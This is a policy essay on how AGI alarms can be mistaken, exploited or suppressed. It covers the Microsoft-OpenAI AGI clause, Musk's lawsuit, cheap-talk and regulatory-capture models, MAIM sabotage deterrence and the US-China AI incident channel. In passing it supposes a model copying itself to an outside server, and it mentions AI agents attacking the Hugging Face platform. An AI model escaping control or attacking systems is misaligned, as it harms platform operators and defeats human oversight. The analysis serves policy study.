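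Another weakness is that analysts judge each piece of evidence separately. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) points out that this discourages them from noticing when two pieces depend on each other. In the invented case, the start dates and the agents' logs might come from one computer system, so a single fault or forgery could produce both. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, also criticises Heuer for offering psychological tips while neglecting errors of logic.

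Simple arithmetic has done better in this research. Accuracy improved when researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for instance by making them add up to 100 per cent, and then averaged several analysts' answers. A ministry could do this with little extra work, using the estimates it already collects.

These experiments may undervalue the first step of Heuer's method, which is to list the possible explanations. When a problem comes with its possible answers, researchers can't test whether this step helps people think of an explanation they had missed. But the step depends on what the people doing it know. American officials could have filled in a careful table about yellow rain and still left out bees, because that explanation came from a telephone call to someone who had studied them. A ministry worried about a developer's research output would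 probably gain more from consulting engineers who have run AI laboratories than from designing a better form for its own staff.

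## How companies can exploit, invent or suppress alarms

An AI company can gain by declaring AGI, warning of danger, accusing a competitor or keeping quiet, often whether or not the alarm is true. Many of the engineers who could help a ministry judge a developer's output work for that developer's rivals or own shares in them.

### Who gains

A company that declares AGI may attract customers and investors, and may also trigger a clause in a contract. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported that the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that either of two events can force Amazon to buy the rest of its shares in the deal. One is a filing for a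 public offering, and the other is a milestone redacted from the published documents. If that milestone is AGI, a declaration could bring OpenAI up to $35 billion within about a week, but outsiders can't tell whether it is AGI or who would decide that it had been reached.

A warning of danger can earn a company a reputation for candour and lead to rules that burden its rivals more than itself. An accusation can delay a competitor's release, and the accuser risks little unless regulators inspect its models too. A company that keeps quiet about a dangerous result can release its product on schedule. It can also preserve a contract that would end at AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI had such a contract for almost seven years, and it gave them opposite interests in when AGI arrived.

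### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract later became a trial exhibit and defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which copied a note from The Verge.

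OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when a system met the definition of AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build its own AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

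GeekWire found in court exhibits that Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the partners' capital, which gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. But Microsoft had no vote on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board had that vote, but it was not always well informed. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. A board in that position could miss AGI even if no one meant to suppress it.

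In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement, which the companies had not disclosed, contained a second test for AGI. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability" to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

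The profit test made commercial sense for Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could at least pay investors what it had promised. But it was a poor measure of intelligence, since a mediocre chatbot might pass it by selling enough advertising. The word "ability" was also ambiguous, so if OpenAI had built a brilliant system and given it away, the two companies could have argued over whether it counted.

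The AGI clause made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, because investors might lose access to the technology just as it became most valuable. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed removing the clause. Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes this remark and notes that billions depended on the term.

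### The expert panel and its removal

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. The table compares the two sets of terms (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
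| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, with exclusive rights only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

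The panel's verdict would therefore have ended some of Microsoft's rights and most of OpenAI's obligation to pay it. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue, getting AGI verified a year sooner would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The panel was a safeguard against a false or premature declaration, but nothing in the announcement allowed it to act before OpenAI declared AGI, even if OpenAI had already built it.

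Neither company publicly named the panel's members or explained who would choose them, what evidence they would see or whether the losing company could appeal. Siegler, a technology commentator, asked how a panel could define AGI when the companies building it couldn't. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process had not changed, without describing either. The panel would have needed mainly accountants to apply the profit test, but people who could compare AI with human workers across the economy to apply the charter's definition.

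The April amendment made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, read this as the end of the AGI clause, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Tech Trenches, a newsletter that cites Axios, reports that Greg Brockman confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

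Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the amendment. Tech Trenches finds the sequence telling but admits it doesn't prove a motive. In one respect the amendment made his claim less suspect, because OpenAI could no longer reduce its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. But a formal declaration under the October terms would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest it. By September, no outside body was publicly known to be responsible for checking such a claim.

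The newsletter also points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would not have proved AGI, since the test covers single tasks instead of whole jobs. But GDPval is closer to the charter's definition than puzzle games are.

### When a statement costs nothing

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes vaguer as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

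Suppose the danger from a new model can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and only the developer knows the true figure. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer wants them 10 points stricter, because stricter rules would hurt its rivals. The developer can't credibly report a danger of 50, because it would also want to report 50 if the true figure were 40.

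In the model, each side's loss is the square of the error, so both dislike large errors much more than small ones. The most the developer can then credibly convey is whether the danger is below or above 30, and the regulator sets the rules at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. At a danger of exactly 30, the developer wants rules of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers 15 and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted rules at least 25 points too strict, nothing it said would tell the regulator anything about the danger.

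A *costly signal* can be more informative. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful. The degree distinguishes able workers if they find it easier to earn than other workers do. Delaying a model can be informative for the same reason. A company that delays its own model for three months gives up sales, and it will do so more readily if it expects the model to cause an expensive accident than if it thinks the model is safe. But a delay is a weak signal if the model wasn't ready anyway.

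### Musk and the pause letter

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk had incorporated a competing AI company, xAI, in Nevada that month, and he announced it in July.

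On a suspicious reading, Musk signed the letter to gain time to catch up. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI but had almost no effect on xAI, which had no model near that level. He also hadn't told the public about the new company when he signed, so readers of the letter could not take his interest into account.

But Musk's concern about AI was much older than xAI. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), his later lawsuit against OpenAI, traces it to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis and describes a 2015 meeting where he urged President Obama to regulate AI. A complaint is a partisan document, but Musk had also warned about AI in public for years. Many of the letter's signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account, so its release did not break the letter's terms.

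Musk's motive remains uncertain, because a person can sincerely fear AGI and still prefer to build it himself. The complaint gives much the same reason for founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Musk's signature was weak evidence of danger because he gave up so little by signing, but that is no reason to dismiss the signatories who had nothing to gain.

### The claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its promise to develop AGI for the public. His complaint claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. As evidence, it cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77 per cent on an advanced test for sommeliers. It also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

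This evidence was genuine but did not support the conclusion. The word "incomplete" counts against the claim, and passing exams falls well short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Musk's complaint made a better argument that OpenAI might suppress a finding of AGI. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Altman returned and most of the board's members left. Musk argued that the new board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, because it would cut off Microsoft's access to the technology. Court exhibits published by GeekWire show that Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, and his colleagues vetted possible board members by text message, and that one of them answered a name with "Strong strong no". Musk's side chose these exhibits to support his case. They are good evidence of Microsoft's influence over the board, but they don't show that the board suppressed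 anything.

Musk had an interest too. The complaint argued that OpenAI had to make AGI available to the public, and xAI could have used the technology if a court had agreed. OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

By the 2026 trial, Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure dismantled, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. On 18 May the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jurors took less than two hours, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Musk had acted in good faith.

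Musk's lawsuit is the clearest example of a company's owner accusing a competitor of having reached AGI. He did not fabricate the alarm, since he relied on published results and nothing shows that he disbelieved the claim. There is no publicly documented case of a company fabricating an AGI alarm about a competitor, but this is only modestly reassuring because a successful forgery would look like an ordinary leak.

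### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Critics of AI warnings accuse large developers of seeking it by talking about catastrophe, either to obtain rules that small developers can't afford to follow or to distract governments from the harm those companies' products already cause.

The essay *AGI Hype* argues for the second version. It compares four outcomes, depending on whether governments write rules for AGI or for existing AI, and whether AGI arrives. It considers only one clearly good for the industry, in which governments write rules for AGI and AGI never arrives. Companies could then sell ordinary AI with few restrictions on how they use other people's work or how much power they accumulate.

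One reader replied that dishonest people may well profit from predictions of AGI, but that this doesn't make AGI less likely. The essay's author largely accepted the point and asked only that governments not rely on the industry's word. The reader also doubted that governments have to choose between addressing present harms and later ones, because rules against present harms might help against both.

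Some of the evidence fits the theory that AI companies frighten people to win regulation. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate panel to create a licensing agency for the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Tech Trenches accuses him of changing his testimony as his market share changed, although he could also have changed his mind. OpenAI's record is also hard to reconcile with a plan that simple. In 2024 it opposed a California bill whose safety duties applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and so would have spared most small rivals.

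Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. For example, a large developer might make $300 million a year and two small ones $40 million each. If a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, the small ones would each lose $10 million a year and close. If the large developer took over their business and its $80 million of profit, it would end up $30 million a year better off.

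Suppose also that, if the danger is real, the rule saves the large developer an average of $100 million in accident costs. The table shows how much the developer gains from a warning that leads to the rule, compared with saying nothing.

| Arrangement | Danger is real | Developer knows there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost for everyone, no penalty for lying | +$130 million | +$30 million |
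| Same cost for everyone, with a $200 million fine and a 25% chance of proving the lie | +$130 million | −$20 million |
| Costs in proportion to profit, no penalty for lying | +$50 million | −$50 million |

In the first arrangement, the developer gains from warning whether or not there is any danger, so the regulator learns nothing from the warning. In the others, a warning is informative because the developer would lose money by lying. These figures leave out any concern the developer has for other people, which would make honest warnings more attractive.

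### Defences against bad-faith alarms

Regulators are more likely to catch a lie if they demand raw evidence with every claim. If a company reports that a rival's model has copied itself to an outside server, the company should hand over the complete logs, the model's settings and the number of attempts. The company could forge the logs, so investigators should also get records from the server's owner, a business that neither company controls. Some evidence, such as a working cyberattack, is too dangerous to publish and should go only to qualified evaluators. Investigators should also work quickly, because a rival state might respond to a forged alarm with sabotage before anyone exposes the forgery.

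With the $200 million fine, lying stops being profitable once the chance of proving it exceeds 15 per cent. But a fine can also silence honest people. An employee who reports a danger gains nothing from putting rivals out of business, so even a small risk of a ruinous penalty may keep her quiet. The penalty should therefore apply only to statements that the speaker knew were false. That makes lies harder to prove, and a company can still evade the rule by making claims that nobody can falsify, such as "We are in the AGI era", which would probably be safe from any fine.

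Imposing the same duties on the accuser is a good defence if companies don't all have to pay the same amount. In the example, the false warning was profitable because the $50 million cost was the same for everyone. A fairer rule would scale costs to a company's size and require the same tests for the accuser's models as for the rival's. An accuser whose own model has the same capability would then risk the same restrictions. This could discourage a sincere company from reporting a danger that its own model also poses, so regulators might give credit to companies that report their own models first.

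Protection for good-faith reports is the main defence against suppression, because employees may be outsiders' only source of information about a result their company wants to hide. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, and Altman said it had never taken anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have deterred staff from speaking. Some recent reporting laws offer legal protection, which needs to cover people who turn out to be wrong, as long as they believed what they reported and had some evidence for it.

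## How a mistaken alarm could lead a rival state to sabotage

A false alarm about a company may cost it a few months of sales, but a government that believes one about another country may attack the computers involved before anyone can use the supposed AGI against it. Some strategists nevertheless think the threat of such attacks could prevent a reckless race to superintelligence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

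*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable a rival's AI project if they think it could give the rival control over them. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

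Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country that alone controlled superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. But they could interfere with its project, because the data centres that train leading models are too big and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A government that expects such interference to stop its project has less reason to start it.

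The interference could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project because of what it believes the rival is about to build, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already begun. A mistaken belief can therefore lead to the same sabotage as a correct one, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that rumours alone can spark fears about a rival's progress.

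### When an attack seems worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that its rival is really making a bid for dominance. Let *L* be the loss it fears from a successful bid, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop the bid, and *K* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Attacking costs *K* for certain, plus *L* whenever the bid is real and the sabotage fails, which comes to *K* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. Attacking is therefore cheaper on average if:

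*p* > *K* ÷ (*s* × *L*)

This is the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, adjusted for a response that may not work. The table shows the threshold for some invented values.

| Situation | *K* | *s* | *L* | Attack if belief exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.5 | 100 | 40% |
| Retaliation would hurt more | 40 | 0.5 | 100 | 80% |
| Sabotage is more likely to work | 20 | 0.8 | 100 | 25% |
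| The state fears a bigger loss | 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 10% |
| The state could live with losing the race | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | Never |

In the starting case, a state that attacks when its belief is just above 40 per cent will hit an innocent project almost six times out of ten, even if its probabilities are accurate.

Suppose the state thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a bid before any alarm. By Bayes' rule, it would need evidence six times as likely under a real bid as under innocent activity to raise that estimate to 40 per cent. But if its leaders came to believe that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world, and raised *L* to 400, they would be on the verge of attacking with no new evidence. Executives who talk about permanent dominance can therefore make sabotage more likely without changing anyone's estimate of what their systems can do.

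The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better information. If the state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bid is real, it loses 45 on average by attacking at once and 50 by doing nothing. Suppose a month's delay would reveal for certain whether the bid was real, but would cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 40 per cent. Waiting would reduce the average loss to 40, because the state would not attack if the bid was not real. If the delay cut the chance of success below 30 per cent, attacking at once would be better. A state that expects its rival to finish within weeks therefore has a reason to act on evidence it would otherwise want to check.

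### Fear, secrecy and suspicion

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a similar "preemptive spiral" in AI, in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so considers attacking first.

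Secrecy can start the same process. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. He thought the dilemma was worst when attackers had the advantage and states could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Suppose an innocent state fears sabotage, so it starts moving its servers to a protected site and stops its scientists from publishing. Its rival had put the chance of a bid at 25 per cent. If a state making a bid is twice as likely to take these precautions as an innocent one, the rival's estimate rises to 40 per cent, the threshold in the starting case.

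The precautions also make sabotage harder. If the finished site would halve the chance of success, the rival's threshold would rise to 80 per cent, far above its current level of suspicion. The innocent state is therefore most at risk while it is still moving the servers, when its rival is already suspicious and sabotage is still easier.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. States may harden them anyway, because the same defences keep out thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missile attacks left, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

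### Can a state see what its rival is building?

In an example from Arnold, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington starts its sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

He thinks chips, computing power and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American models and needed far less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, and a country's research may be spread across many laboratories and sites.

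Spying could fill some of the gaps, but agents who can monitor a project can often steal from it too, so the rival has good reason to keep them out. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes them look less advanced, to try to avoid sabotage. If the other side discovered the deception, it would probably trust later reassurances less, even true ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence. In their view, intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say MAIM would reduce the danger through data centre inspections, checks on chip locations and continuing talks. Arnold had objected in an article a month earlier that some of the necessary inspection tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

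Their reply is right about the intelligence agencies, but a doctrine can still change how readily governments act. Hendrycks and Khoja hope international norms will become more accepting of sabotage against bids for superintelligence. If greater acceptance halved what a state loses by carrying out sabotage in the starting case, the threshold would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, and states would attack on weaker evidence. Better inspections would make that evidence more accurate, so MAIM would be safest if the inspections came first. They expect the reverse order, because they think states will accept inspections only once the threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to.

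### Red lines and escalation

A *red line* is an act that a state says it will respond to. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that states can't monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be a vacuous threshold and instead propose *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy.

This concept is more precise, but an outsider would still struggle to detect recursion, since a sudden jump in research output can also have innocent causes. Its speed also matters. The critic David Abecassis thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

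They also argue that red lines can be useful without being exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, whereas two governments that agreed on a red line for AI could still disagree about whether one of them had crossed it.

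Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, raise another objection. In their commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. They argue that a rival would be about as badly off giving up its programme as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still help, because defences use up money that the rival would otherwise spend on research, and small acts of sabotage can signal that worse will follow.

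The rival might not understand that signal, though. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, its engineers may blame a faulty chip and miss the sabotage, or they may blame a foreign state when a chip really was faulty. Officials could also have mistaken the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 for a government operation. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible, but a government that retaliates against the wrong country has still started a conflict by mistake.

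*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and two conclusions. Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford also doubt MAIM's premise that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. This disagreement is about the size of *L*. If Delaney and Wildeford are right, both governments have less to fear and should demand much stronger evidence before they attack.

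RAND researchers have also proposed ways to make sabotage less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. A rival would then gain less by attacking it, provided the industry gets through the risky period before its defences are ready.

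### Would a warning shot slow the race?

A limited AI disaster might frighten both sides into slowing down before either considered sabotage. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In his model, two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI works safely and is worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs *each* state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

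Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A state prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the *suicide region*, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

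Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything. A state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it expects to gain from leading only if AGI is worth more than 37.5. If AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Each state therefore wants to lead, although neither would lose anything if both held back. Raising *D* to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but moves the second to 262.5, which makes the suicide region between them much wider.

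Tan concludes that warning shots will fail to deter states, because the race will still be winner-takes-all. In the model, a disaster that convinces everyone that *D* is larger does not affect the decision to lead, while one that convinces them AGI is less likely to work safely has a modest effect. If π, the probability that AGI works safely, fell from 0.8 to 0.5, states would start to prefer leading at a value of 20 instead of 12.5.

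A warning shot could even speed up the race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If a state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, then with *D* at 100 the first threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, so the state would rather deploy a nearly worthless AGI than let its rival go first. A government might reason this way if it blamed an accident on its rival's carelessness.

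The cancellation holds only if a state is sure that its rival will deploy when it waits. If the rival might also wait, both sides could avoid any loss. With AGI worth 25 and *D* at 100, waiting is better unless the chance that the rival will deploy is above 50 per cent. With *D* at 1,000, that threshold rises to 95 per cent, so a larger catastrophe does encourage restraint. A false report that the rival is about to deploy is dangerous because it could raise a cautious state's estimate of that chance above the threshold.

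In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable if the harm from an AGI disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says that their model describes states before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Whether warning shots can work therefore depends partly on whether Washington and Beijing each still think the other might stop.

The winner-takes-all assumption is just as important. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 40 per cent of the prize, because both thresholds are then 62.5. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, and also recommends a penalty for whoever deploys an unsafe system, although it is hard to see who could collect it from a great power.

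### The US-China incident channel

The U.S. and Chinese governments both regarded Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a potential cyberweapon. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported that the model's debut had prompted quiet diplomatic discussions about an emergency channel. Nothing public suggests that Beijing responded with the sabotage MAIM predicts, though outsiders can't rule out a covert attempt. One reason may be that Mythos was not a bid for superintelligence.

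The idea of a channel dated from talks in California in 2023. American officials went to Switzerland the following year with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

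In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

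Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might prompt a call. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought a call would likely follow if an autonomous agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

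Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't warn a foreign government about an incident it doesn't know about. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

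Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also describes the agreement more narrowly, as covering any "major military operation", which might not include a covert cyberattack on a data centre.

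VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal round in November. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further limited China's remote access to advanced chips, which probably did little to ease the suspicion Sullivan described.

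### Lessons from the hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter link, so each side sent written text in its own language and had time to think before replying. Operators sent test messages every hour, so they would quickly notice a fault.

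In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers tracking the planes might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Later agreements, known as *confidence-building measures*, specified when the superpowers had to warn each other. A 1971 agreement covered unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems and unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. From 1988 each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The table compares these arrangements with what the United States and China had announced by late November 2026.

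| Question | Cold War agreements | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a warning? | Operators at permanently staffed terminals | Not announced |
| What requires a warning? | Listed events, including certain nuclear incidents and planned missile launches | "Serious incidents", not defined |
| What must it contain? | For a missile launch, the date, launch area and impact area | Not announced |

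*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Experience supports this. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A warning also has to reach the right people. In 1995, Norway notified Russia of a rocket launch, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

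A direct equivalent for AI would be advance notice of large cyber exercises involving AI agents, so that an escaped agent would not look like a foreign attack. The two countries could also agree to report any agent that entered the other's networks and share the technical details needed to stop it.

A call is less useful when one state suspects the other of secretly building superintelligence, because a guilty government would deny it just as an innocent one would. Letting inspectors into a data centre is more informative. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is guilty, and that an innocent rival would admit inspectors half the time but a guilty one only a tenth of the time. If the rival admits them, the estimated chance of guilt falls to about 17 per cent before the inspectors have looked at anything, well below the 40 per cent at which the state would attack.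 If the rival refuses, it rises to about 64 per cent. States would therefore do better to agree on inspections before a crisis than to demand them during one.

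## How the public and markets react

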